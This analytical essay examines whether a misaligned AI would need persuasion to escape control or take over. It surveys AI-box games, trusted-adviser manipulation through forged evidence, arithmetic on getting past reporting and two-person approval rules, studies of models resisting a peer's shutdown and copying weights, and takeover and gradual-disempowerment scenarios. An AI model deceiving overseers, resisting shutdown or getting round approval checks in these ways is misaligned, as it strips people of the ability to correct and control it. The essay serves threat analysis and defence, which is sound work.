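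A game with matches shows what a guaranteed win involves. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player takes one match, then answers each of the opponent's moves by taking enough to make the two moves add up to four. The opponent faces 20 matches, then 16, 12, 8 and 4, and loses no matter how clever they are. But the strategy works only because the opponent has to move, so it guarantees nothing against someone who can leave the game.

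A gatekeeper can leave or, as Yudkowsky admits, say no without rebutting anything, although the rules of his AI-box games made the gatekeeper keep talking for an agreed time. A brilliant argument therefore can't force the gatekeeper to agree, so the AI has to change what the gatekeeper wants. Defenders of the view can reply that the AI would start doing so long before the gatekeeper thought of leaving, and that leaving would hurt a company that relies on the AI to keep its servers running. This is a good reply, but it makes the AI's power depend largely on being useful, which doesn't take extraordinary eloquence.

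A large gap in intelligence does not guarantee control. *About the AI Box Experiment* points out that humans cannot take over a cat's mind through a terminal that a cat could use. This example understates what an AI could do by talking, since people act on written messages and cats can't read, but it does show that control depends on the channel of communication as well as the gap in intelligence. Bostrom compared a superintelligence's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, in which the larger brain brings no comparable power. *levels of superpersuasion* similarly says that a far superhuman chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces.

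*Could a superintelligence out argue a doomer* poses a puzzle for people who expect AI to destroy humanity. If a superintelligence could rationally convince them that doom is unlikely, then doom is probably unlikely, and if it could not, there is a limit to its persuasion. The puzzle works only if the AI argues honestly, because someone who believes in near-irresistible persuasion can say that the AI would convince them whether or not the conclusion was true.

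The weakest part of the claim is that a superintelligence could persuade people of absolutely anything, and not everyone who worries about AI persuasion accepts it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It says the AI probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to. The difference makes sense because anyone can check the sum, while advisers do sometimes betray people and an AI could forge the evidence.

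### If the claim is false

Yudkowsky's wider case does not depend on near-irresistible persuasion. His list for MIRI gives several examples of an AI dangerous enough to kill everyone, and only one involves an AI that can treat humans as "manipulable machinery". In another, people have authorised the AI to build molecular machines. An AI might also get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put together the ingredients for such machines, or hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Limiting an AI's ability to persuade would not affect its hacking and would make little difference to whether it could hire someone.

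The cap would matter more for Yudkowsky's view that boxing can work only on relatively weak AIs because the human operators are not secure. If the operators could reliably refuse, a much stronger AI might stay in its box. But people would have built it to use its output. Yudkowsky argues that humans could not fully check any plan powerful enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. If they carried out such a plan anyway, a misaligned AI could get what it wanted without asking them to let it out.

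## The view that ordinary persuasion, applied to many people, would be enough

A misaligned AI may need someone's help, but not any particular person's. Fraudsters in the same position send one message to thousands of people and keep talking only to those who answer. People who take the middle position think an AI could work this way too, choosing whom to approach and dropping anyone who refused.

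Two online essays from 2026 argue for this view with different scenarios. In *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, the AI helps ambitious people gain power. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the AI occasionally lies to people who have good reason to trust it.

### Backing several people at once

Dictators such as Hitler and Stalin could order a whole country to build weapons and infrastructure, and Stalin got the atomic bomb. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that if a human could reach that position, an AI could reach it by helping an ambitious human. The AI would not need to pick the winner in advance, because it could support a "portfolio" of human proxies and put its effort behind whichever of them made progress.

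The obvious objection is that dictators are lucky. Lenin spent years failing until a war gave him an opening, and most people with such ambitions never get one. The essay replies that an AI can also fail for years, and can help to destabilise a country in the meantime. It may not have to wait long, since AI itself could cause a crisis by putting huge numbers of people out of work. The essay also argues that Lenin and Hitler were not merely lucky, because they wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. This argument is weak, since plenty of people have written down such plans and got nowhere. But backing many proxies does make luck matter less, provided they don't all need the same piece of luck.

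The AI would also need followers. The author concedes that religions win few adult converts and have grown mostly through high birth rates and conquest, and suggests that an AI could start with children if adults proved too stubborn. But the author doubts this would be necessary, because some adults have already become attached to chatbots.

The most valuable target in the essay is the head of an AI company. Such a company's models write code that runs almost everywhere, so an AI that persuaded its leader could use that code to spread spyware, and could reach close to a billion people through the company's chat service. However, this target doesn't fit the rest of the argument, which relies on approaching many people. Only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so the AI couldn't make up for refusals by trying a hundred more leaders. If each of five leaders had a 1% chance of agreeing,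 the chance that at least one did would be about 5%.

A commenter on the essay describes a more modest version, in which a likeable but not necessarily very clever AI gets to know several talented people and brings them together. Five people with different skills who trust one another through the AI can do things that none could do alone, such as winning over a politician who normally avoids computers. This seems more plausible than the plan with dictators, because each person only has to do a bit more of what they already wanted to do.

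Another weakness of the plan to use dictators as proxies is that a dictator who has won power no longer has much reason to listen to the AI. The author expects modern surveillance to help future dictators control their subordinates, but it would not help the AI control the dictator unless the AI ran the surveillance.

Another commenter asks what an AI would do with political power if it still needed humans to keep civilisation going. A reply in the comments says it would convince everyone that the problem of making AI safe had been solved, speed up the development of robots that could replace human workers, and then take over. This would take years longer and require fooling many more people. The essay's author doesn't expect this to happen, and thinks an AI would have much quicker routes, such as research on tiny self-replicating machines. The author uses the argument about proxies to show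 that even the slow, political route is open.

### Whether society would push back

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* began as a reply to a friend who thought society would adapt. The friend argued that a computer can be hacked suddenly, but people notice strange events, resist, and learn from them. The friend also compared power to an efficient market, in which ambitious people are always looking for easy ways to get power, so few are left.

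The author replied by pointing to powerful historical figures, and later added that revolutions are common and that the market for power has not withstood political geniuses in times of crisis. These examples show that resistance sometimes fails, but not how often, because a list of successful dictators leaves out everyone whom rivals, police or voters stopped. Other countries eventually defeated Napoleon and Hitler, but only after years of war, and a reaction that slow may not help against an AI that needs only a few months to take power.

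People are already working on defences. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a second AI, a warden, that watches a conversation and can warn the person in it, and tests this on decisions such as whom to hire and whether to grant access to data. People would soon ignore a system that often gave false warnings, so the test also measures whether wardens put people off good advice from a harmless assistant. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds notes to a chat to point out manipulative tactics.

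Pushback plays a large part in the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). An escaped AI writes to the leaders of several dozen countries and offers to work for them. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that runs the AI, and offers a share of its own computing power to those that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries refuse these terms and start using the escaped AI, cautiously at first. In the end, the AI and its main ally put their chance of taking over at only 10% and bargain for a share of outer space instead.

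This is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how governments would behave, but it is a reasonable picture of adaptation that limits an AI without stopping it. Besides persuading governments, the escaped AI trades with them, offering real military and technical help to those that fear being left behind. If its persuasive ability were capped, it would lose some hosts, but probably not the most desperate ones.

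### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person the AI approaches has a 1% chance of agreeing, which would be a dismal record for a salesperson. If the AI approaches 100 people, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

Now suppose that one report ends the campaign, as in the earlier example of the administrator, and that each person who refuses has a 5% chance of making one. The chance that the AI succeeds before anyone reports it is

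0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.17

The campaign lasts about 17 approaches on average, so having a million people to approach would hardly help. The table gives the chance of at least one success within 100 approaches, for a weak persuader and for one ten times as good.

| Chance that a person who refuses reports it | 1% chance of agreeing | 10% chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost 100% |
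| 0.5% | 52% | 96% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% |

The middle position is right that an AI can make up for weak persuasion by approaching many people, but only if the people who refuse keep quiet, so that failed attempts do it no harm. If nobody reports an attempt, even a very poor persuader will probably find a helper, and better persuasion adds fairly little. If one refusal in five leads to a report, the better persuader is about seven times as likely to succeed.

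Failures can also be connected without anyone reporting them. Suppose the AI tells everyone the same cover story, and there is a 1% chance that it fools all of them and a 99% chance that it fools nobody. Each person has a 1% chance of agreeing, but even after 100 approaches the AI's chance of success is only 1%. Real people fall between this case and full independence, because they read the same news and take the same security training.

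A rule that two people must agree is far harder to get past. If two particular administrators must both approve wider access, and each independently has a 1% chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Fifty such pairs would give the AI only a 0.5% chance. If the second administrator approves whatever the first approves, the rule protects much less, and the chance for each pair rises towards 1%. The rule is also weaker if the AI can use any two people. If it can try 100 people and nobody reports the attempts, at least two would agree 26% of the time.

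These figures all assume that people are equally persuadable, which favours the defenders. In a company of 1,000 people, ten might agree half the time and the rest only 0.5% of the time, which still averages about 1%. With a 5% chance of a report after each refusal, an AI that approaches people at random succeeds about 17% of the time, as before. One that starts with the ten succeeds about 95% of the time. Even if only one in five of the people it picked were susceptible, it would succeed about 70% of the time. Knowing whom to ask could therefore help an AI more than a large gain in persuasive skill, although nobody knows how well an AI could identify susceptible people.

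### The adviser who is usually right

An administrator who gets a strange request from an unknown sender may well report it. If their own AI assistant recommends something slightly odd, they will probably just accept or decline. An AI that people already rely on might therefore fail to persuade them many times with little risk of being reported.

The argument about trusted advisers grew out of tabletop exercises in which players act out a future with very capable AI. At one point in the exercise, AIs outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and make AI research a hundred times faster, and players have to decide how persuasive these AIs are. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that most players guess too low because they picture a salesman.

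The author instead describes a manipulation that takes no unusual eloquence. A busy politician has an AI that has often been right about surprising things. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI warns that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is rarely at work. A think tank's report makes the adviser's record look poor, and angry emails arrive from constituents, but AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find.

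The politician is making an understandable mistake about evidence. If an adviser has made 200 claims and all were true, a standard rule for estimating the chance that the next one is true adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, which gives 201/202, or 99.5%. But the rule assumes that the next claim is like the earlier ones, and an AI that plans to lie once can choose when. Until then it gives the same answers as an honest AI, so 200 correct answers are evidence that it is competent but not that it is loyal. If the politician started out thinking there was a 10% chance that the AI was misaligned, the estimate should still be 10% after those answers.

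The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments adopt technology slowly, so the AI would have nobody to advise. The author replies that adoption is well under way. In January 2026, for example, the US defense secretary announced that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

Others object that people resist claims they don't want to believe. The author replies that politicians have a strong incentive to believe a useful adviser whatever it claims, because those who distrust good advice fall behind those who take it. The AI can also present a request as good for the politician's constituents and re-election, and it will be advising the politician's colleagues too. Officials who were actively suspicious and routinely checked what the AI told them would limit the manipulation, but the author expects few to do either.

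One experiment gives reason for caution about this view. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a real lottery prize they would donate if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the chatbot's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to donate. This result may not extend to technical questions, however, because most people can decide how generous to be without expert help, while a politician may be unable to judge a technical claim without it.

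The remaining objection is that someone will expose the lie. The author doubts that this would help much, noting how long tobacco executives kept insisting that smoking was safe. The AI might also filter or summarise the news so that the politician never saw the correction. People did eventually accept that smoking is harmful, but a correction that comes decades late doesn't help if the decision was irreversible.

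A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* mentions a case in which an error was corrected much more quickly, but still after the decision. British police banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, citing evidence that an AI had made up, including an earlier visit to the UK that never happened. The local police chief resigned after this came out. The false evidence got into an official decision even though the AI was not trying to persuade anyone.

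### Whether stronger persuasion would matter

In the comments on the essay about trusted advisers, its author is not sure that the AI's persuasive ability "needs to be that good", because the AI influences people mostly through the trust it has earned and its control over what they see.

A critic in the comments argued that if persuasive skill matters so little, the real problem is the temptation to defer to a very competent machine, and calling it persuasion is misleading. The critic added that politicians already have technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived them. The author replied that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves and hear from people who disagree, whereas an AI could advise many of them at once and summarise opposing arguments for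 them. The two largely agreed once it was clear that the author had more capable AIs in mind than the critic did.

The critic is right about the label, but a planted lie is still manipulation, so the scenario does need ordinary persuasion. The politician's story would hardly change if the AI were no more persuasive than a skilled fraudster. It would fail if the AI could not lie at all, unless people had handed the AI the decision anyway.

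The number of lies the AI needs matters more than how well it tells them. The author argues that the AI has to succeed only occasionally, while people have to be vigilant all the time. Suppose staff thoroughly check one recommendation in ten, and finding any lie leads them to stop using the AI. A single lie gets through 90% of the time, but a plan that needs 20 lies succeeds only 0.9^20, or 12%, of the time. The author's argument is therefore strong for a catastrophe that depends on one or two decisions, but much weaker for the kind mentioned in the comments, in which many individually harmless decisions are catastrophic together.

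### Rival AIs

A politician with two AI advisers can ask each about the other. The essay on trusted advisers calls this a potential reason for hope, but mostly assumes that different AIs would collude, in order to explore a pessimistic case.

Evidence on whether AI systems would help one another is mixed. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight leading models tested sometimes protected another model from shutdown without being told to. They slipped errors into their answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms and tried to copy the other model's weights to another server. They did this more often when the other model had been cooperative, and up to 99% of the time in some conditions.

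Other experiments found AIs willing to tell on each other. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without evidence. In one test they did so in 50 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for agents with no such history. But when an auditor asked, none of them covered for its partner, and they admitted that the records they were supposed to check had never arrived.

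Whether AI agents report a teammate's cheating seems to depend heavily on the model they run on. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put AI agents into teams with a scripted teammate that announced it had cheated on a coding task. Agents running on two Claude models mentioned the cheating in about 87% to 97% of their final reports, and agents running on five other models did so in 0% to 20%. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message, so its silence isn't evidence about loyalty. Telling the agents that a human auditor was reading the team's chat barely changed how often they reported the cheating.

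The trusted-adviser scenario doesn't require collusion. A rival AI may not expose the lie because nobody has shown it the relevant documents or asked it to look. If it does expose the lie, the politician may dismiss it as an ordinary mistake or believe the wrong AI. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, two AIs examine each other for signs of misalignment. The misaligned one has already deleted the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in the other's. The human experts find the results ambiguous, but the government still shuts the misaligned AI down.

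An honest AI should have some advantage in such a dispute, because a false story has to fit the facts at every point. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers modest support, since models in its debates were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their prior beliefs. But judges who compared individual arguments side by side tended to rate the ones that went against the model's beliefs as higher in quality. The debates were also about subjective questions, so the results are a poor guide to whether an AI can hide a forged document.

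Collusion matters most when people have set AIs to watch one another. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests giving AI agents a bounty for each report of misconduct that an overseer verifies. The essay on trusted advisers recommends giving AIs with conflicting goals the chance to catch each other's lies, and making it hard for copies of one AI to coordinate, for example by not giving them a large shared memory.

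The reliability of the watchers may matter more than their number. If three AIs each had an independent 10% chance of reporting a lie, there would be a 73% chance that none of them reported it. With a single AI that had a 90% chance of reporting it, the lie would go unreported only 10% of the time. To get past a mixed group, a misaligned AI would need every reliable watcher to stay silent, a difficulty it also faces when it needs several administrators to sign.

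## The view that a catastrophe needs no one to be persuaded against their judgement

Companies already give AI agents passwords, budgets and access to their servers, because the agents save them money. People who take the fourth position think that enough ordinary decisions like these could end in catastrophe, even if no AI ever persuaded anyone against their judgement.

Their scenarios differ in what happens after people hand over the work. AIs may attack, institutions may stop serving people, or a small group of humans may use AI to seize power or commit mass murder. Somebody still has to agree to something in every scenario, so it matters who agrees and why.

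### A population of human-level AIs

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky considers whether AIs could overthrow humanity if they all tried to, leaving aside why they would try. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not "subtly manipulate us". He excludes manipulation only as an outcome, and still lists it among the means AIs could use.

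Karnofsky's AIs are no cleverer than people. Each can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and the danger comes from their numbers. Developing a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level AI could afterwards run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky bases his estimate on a report by Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second:

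10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

This figure depends heavily on how companies train their models. A commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* proposed a different check. Language models go through most of their training text only once, so a company that spent its training budget again on running the model could produce about as much text as the model had trained on. Suppose the training text was 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. The budget would pay for 600 billion seconds of work, or about 19,000 copies for a year. That is closer to the staff of one large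 company than to the population of a country. Karnofsky's argument could still hold with fewer copies at the start, because he expects the copies to pay for more copies, but the AIs would have to avoid suspicion for longer.

He expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable.

| Step | Who has to agree | Why they would |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs huge numbers of copies | Its managers | The copies earn money and speed up research |
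| AIs spread through the economy, and some operate vehicles, robots or military drones | Customers and armed forces | The AIs are useful and mostly behave well |
| AIs get a "headquarters", meaning servers and property that humans can't easily shut down | Human helpers, or nobody if the AIs secretly take over servers they already run on | Payment, a promise, a threat or a false story |
| AIs make money, build factories and develop weapons there | Suppliers and contractors | They see orders from a paying customer |
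| AIs everywhere act together to overpower humans | Nobody | The AIs now rely on force |

Persuasion matters most for getting the headquarters, but Karnofsky describes several other ways AIs could get it. They might find security holes in a company's servers and use the machines for themselves while appearing to work for the company. They might also rent servers by posing as a customer, since customers rarely have to appear in person. AIs no more persuasive than an ordinary fraudster would find fewer allies, but they could still use these other methods.

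Karnofsky thinks the danger might be even greater if humans deliberately ran only a few AIs, because a rogue one would then have plenty of spare computing power to use. It could hack into enough servers to copy itself, recruit a few people and start making money. This might look to an outsider like a few traders renting servers.

The attack itself has a different weakness because it requires the AIs to trust one another. Another commenter on the essay expects companies to use AI to oversee their AIs, and points out that any method the AIs used to find allies would also help the overseers. If AIs plotted by email, for example, a human could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. One reply is that nobody should take effective oversight for granted. Even so, Karnofsky's scenario may depend more on whether AIs can win over other AIs than on whether they can win over people.

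### Systems that people can't afford to switch off

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a slow loss of control and a sudden one. Only the sudden one can happen without much persuasion.

In the slow version, the problem arises because trial and error works best for goals that people can easily measure. An AI can test many messages to learn which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. As AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, a police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and investors who want to improve the world might end up with advisers who only convince them that they are improving it. No AI has to be plotting anything. But Christiano says that human reasoning eventually can't compete with "sophisticated, systematized manipulation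 and deception", so this version doesn't belong among the scenarios that need no persuasion. If AIs could only inform people honestly, people would have a much better chance of noticing the problem and correcting the targets.

In the sudden version, training happens to produce some AIs that seek influence. These AIs do well in tests because that helps them gain influence. People put them to work because they are useful, and they stay useful until society could not recover if many of them failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes some systems to fail or turn on their users, which worsens the crisis and leads other systems to do the same. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. This version requires people to agree only to use the systems, and those who agree get real benefits from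 them.

The AIs might not all turn against humans at the same time. Those with the most influence have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police one another. But a general breakdown can happen without a plan. Many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. They also fought one another, so the example gives little reason to expect the AIs to rule together, but a war between AIs could also be disastrous for humans.

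In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a further reason why people might be unable to take the work back. Once people have handed their work to AIs equivalent to 100 billion employees, they have no other way of getting it done, and the AIs are powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. At that point the AIs would not need to persuade people to keep them.

### Gradual disempowerment

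*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which no AI needs to seek power. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people. States that live mainly off oil revenue give some idea of the result, since they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

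People agree to every step along the way:

- Managers replace staff with AI because their competitors are doing so, and then let it make investment decisions because human review is too slow.
- Workers stop training for jobs that AI is about to take, which leaves employers with even fewer alternatives to AI.
- Governments automate their offices, police and armies to save money and to keep up with other countries.
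- Politicians ask AI what laws to pass and how to write them, because the laws have become too complicated to handle without it.

By the end, people have little income of their own and can't threaten a revolt or usefully go on strike. In the milder version, they may still live comfortably but have no real say. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

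A simple example shows why nobody has to be fooled. Suppose each of 100 firms gains 5 by replacing its staff with AI, and each replacement costs every firm 0.1, because people without wages buy less. A firm that replaces its staff is better off by 4.9 whatever the others do. So they all do it, and each loses 5 overall (5 − 100 × 0.1 = −5). Every manager could foresee this and still make the same choice. A law that stopped all 100 firms from replacing their staff would leave them better off, so the outcome depends largely on whether anyone can pass and enforce one.

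*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of scenario as unintentional and traces a similar path, from the widespread use of AI to people losing their jobs and being unable to pay for basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, for example by meeting people's needs. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI, it no longer depends on its citizens' work, while they depend on it completely.

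Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are usually afraid to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that voting works only while humans staff the offices, courts and police that enforce the result. That may be right, but then disempowerment has to go very far before people lose their main means of stopping it.

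*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. An economic crisis, a chip shortage or a political decision to slow down could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could still intervene, but point out that a country that gave up the benefits of AI might fall behind those that did not.

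Gradual disempowerment therefore needs very little persuasion, but a lot of time and a long failure to cooperate. One branch of the argument does need strong persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues' most extreme account of culture describes systems of manipulation that can "reliably override human judgment", which is close to irresistible persuasion. If no such systems are possible, the economic and political parts of the argument would still hold.

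### People who use AI to seize power or to kill

Plotters have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Even totalitarian rulers need people to run their security services. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and co-authors argue that AI could replace the people a plotter would otherwise have to win over.

Suppose a plotter needs 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of going along with the coup. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If AI can do the work of 17 of them, the plotter needs only three people, and the chance rises to 0.8^3, or 51%. Real commanders watch one another and tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so the real gap would be smaller. The AI replacements would also have to obey. If all 17 were copies of one model, the coup could fail because the model was built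 to refuse, or the plotter could gain all 17 posts through a hidden loyalty built into it.

For this to work, armed forces must first adopt AI widely, which they have good reason to do if their rivals do. Someone must then gain control of the AIs. A head of state might order them to obey, or a senior person at an AI company might build in a secret loyalty with the help of a few engineers or AIs that do the engineering. The plotter might have to lie to colleagues or pressure them, but this takes only ordinary human persuasion, and the AI doesn't have to persuade anyone.

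A successful coup of this kind would leave humans in charge, so it would not itself be an AI takeover, but it would be a catastrophe if the rest of humanity could never regain control. A commenter on the post argues that a coup would also make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power. The plotter would have to trust the AIs to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to keep them in check. A misaligned AI could then gain control of an army without persuading any soldiers.

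Deliberate misuse needs even less persuasion by AI. A group that wants to kill a great many people might use AI to help it make a biological weapon. Its members are already willing and can do the physical work themselves. They would have to get past the AI's safeguards and might have to lie to suppliers, but the humans would do both. How far AI can make up for a group's lack of skill is hard to know, but it doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is.

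Such an attack could cause mass death but not extinction. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, notes in Scientific American that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet. Isolated communities would be especially hard to reach. To kill everyone, the attackers or their AI would have to keep attacking after society had collapsed.

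### Whether software needs willing hands

The best reason to think that a misaligned AI would have to persuade people is that it can't carry things or open doors for itself, as human plotters and terrorists can. Vermeer's team concluded that causing extinction would require such persuasion.

The simplest answer is that people routinely do physical work for money. In February 2026, two software developers launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported that the site soon had more than 11,000 job ads, including one that offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. By March, the site had hundreds of thousands of workers, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher,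 2026).

The site is much better evidence that people will work for AIs than that AIs can organise anything difficult. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. The company says on its page at its investor, Y Combinator, that more ambitious experiments, such as a laundromat that an AI manages, are helping it learn how agents coordinate people and recover from failures, but a laundromat is much easier to run than a secret weapons programme.

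Hiring someone for ordinary work is also very different from persuading them to betray a duty. A courier who delivers a sealed box only has to decide whether the pay is good enough. A guard asked to let a stranger into a data centre knows that this is wrong, could lose their job for agreeing, and may well report the request. An AI with enough money could offer a bribe, but the guard might report that too. A plan that needs only couriers is therefore much safer for the AI than one that needs a guard.

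An AI might be able to split some plans into jobs that each look harmless. One person rents a warehouse, another installs shelves, and a third signs for deliveries. None of them betrays a duty or knows enough to object. But if knowing the purpose would have made them refuse, the AI is relying on their ignorance, and it may have to lie to keep their help when someone asks what the warehouse is for. If anyone does ask, even scenarios with paid workers tend to need a little ordinary manipulation.

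Splitting up the work doesn't avoid people whose duty is to ask questions. Sellers of dangerous materials may have to check who their customers are, and banks look for suspicious payments. A plan that has to go through these gatekeepers depends on how well they do their job.

An AI that already runs physical equipment may not need to hire anyone. Karnofsky expects AIs to operate cars, robots and military drones in the normal course of business, and an AI that controls enough drones could defend territory. Everyone who agreed to let AIs run this equipment would have done so because it worked better that way. How useful the equipment would be to a misaligned AI would depend on practical details, such as whether a human could still take over by hand and how long the machines could run without maintenance.

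Maintenance is also the main problem with robots. A commenter on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* pointed out that an AI would gain nothing by defeating humanity if the power stations then failed. Another replied that the AI would not need a whole economy, because it could run on existing chips for 30 years and use salvaged parts while it rebuilt. The first commenter answered that robots break down too, so somebody would have to run power stations, drive trucks and build new robots. The commenter thought this would take many thousands of humanoid robots, and that a million would probably be enough.

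As of late 2026, humanoid robots can do some factory jobs but are nowhere near able to keep even a small economy running without people. This is a strong argument against sudden human extinction in the near future, at least if the AI wants to survive. It is a much weaker argument against a takeover, because an AI in control could keep people running the power stations by paying or threatening them, without having to convince them of anything.

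*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer's team, argues that an AI would be in no hurry once humans had lost control. It could wait for better robots or build them. Waiting is riskier before a takeover, because people may discover the AI's aims or build a rival to it. But people are already developing robots for their own reasons, so an AI that stayed useful and kept quiet about its aims might get the robots it needs without asking anyone to build them.

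### Keeping people from reversing course

It is easy to see why people would hand work over to AI, but harder to explain why they would never take it back. Many of these scenarios rely on ordinary levels of persuasion to explain why they don't take it back.

A misaligned AI has to hide its aims while people can still switch it off. In *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the idea that AIs could deceive humans "core to the risk". He thinks developers may accidentally train AIs to deceive them. When developers misjudge how well a task went, they reward an AI that made things look good and penalise one that told the truth.

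Karnofsky's scenario would probably fail if AIs could not deceive anyone, since a manager could ask them whether they were planning a revolt. But hiding something takes a different skill from persuading someone. An AI might only need to file a false report that nobody checks, or behave well whenever it suspects a test. Better monitoring would do more to stop this than teaching managers to resist clever arguments.

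Gradual disempowerment involves no secret plan, and the persuasion takes place in public. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, much as tobacco companies did for decades. They note that AI companies already have reasons to resist regulation. Most of these persuaders would be human, at least at first, and they would only have to keep people from agreeing on what to do about losing control, rather than convince them that losing it was a good idea.

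Small effects can matter a lot when many parties must all agree. Suppose ten governments must agree before any of them will slow down, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.8^10, or 11%. If lobbying reduces each government's chance to 70%, the chance that all ten agree falls to 0.7^10, or 3%. The same arithmetic protects a company that requires several people to approve an AI's request for wider access, but here it hinders the people who want to restrain AI. If only two governments had to agree, the same lobbying would reduce the chance from 64% to 49%, which is a serious loss but still leaves roughly even odds.

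Persuasion would matter most after people notice a problem and before they become unable to do without the systems causing it. But they might not notice in time. Christiano worries that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them accept the drawbacks of relying less on AI. They would then keep relying on it, and no one would have needed to persuade them.

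## Whether a determined gatekeeper can be talked round: the AI-box games

People may give a useful AI a great deal of power without any persuasion, but if an AI's makers distrust it and seal it in a computer, it gets none until somebody lets it out. Since 2002, people have played AI-box games, with a human in the AI's role, to find out whether such an AI could talk its way past a gatekeeper who expects it to try.

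Some writers treat it as settled that an AI could talk its gatekeepers round. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) describes scientists running an alien AI program in a sealed computer on the moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. It says that, according to current research, "even well-designed boxes are useless" because a clever enough AI will persuade or trick its keepers. But nobody has a superintelligence to test, so the direct evidence comes almost entirely from humans pretending to be one.

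### The rules

The players type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. Under the protocol on Yudkowsky's website, the AI player may lie, plead and make threats inside the story, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or threaten them in real life. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may argue badly, drop out of character or simply keep saying no. The gatekeeper wins if they have not released the AI when time runs out, unless the AI player tempts them to continue the conversation.

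A release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. The AI player does not win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. Both players also agree to keep the conversation secret.

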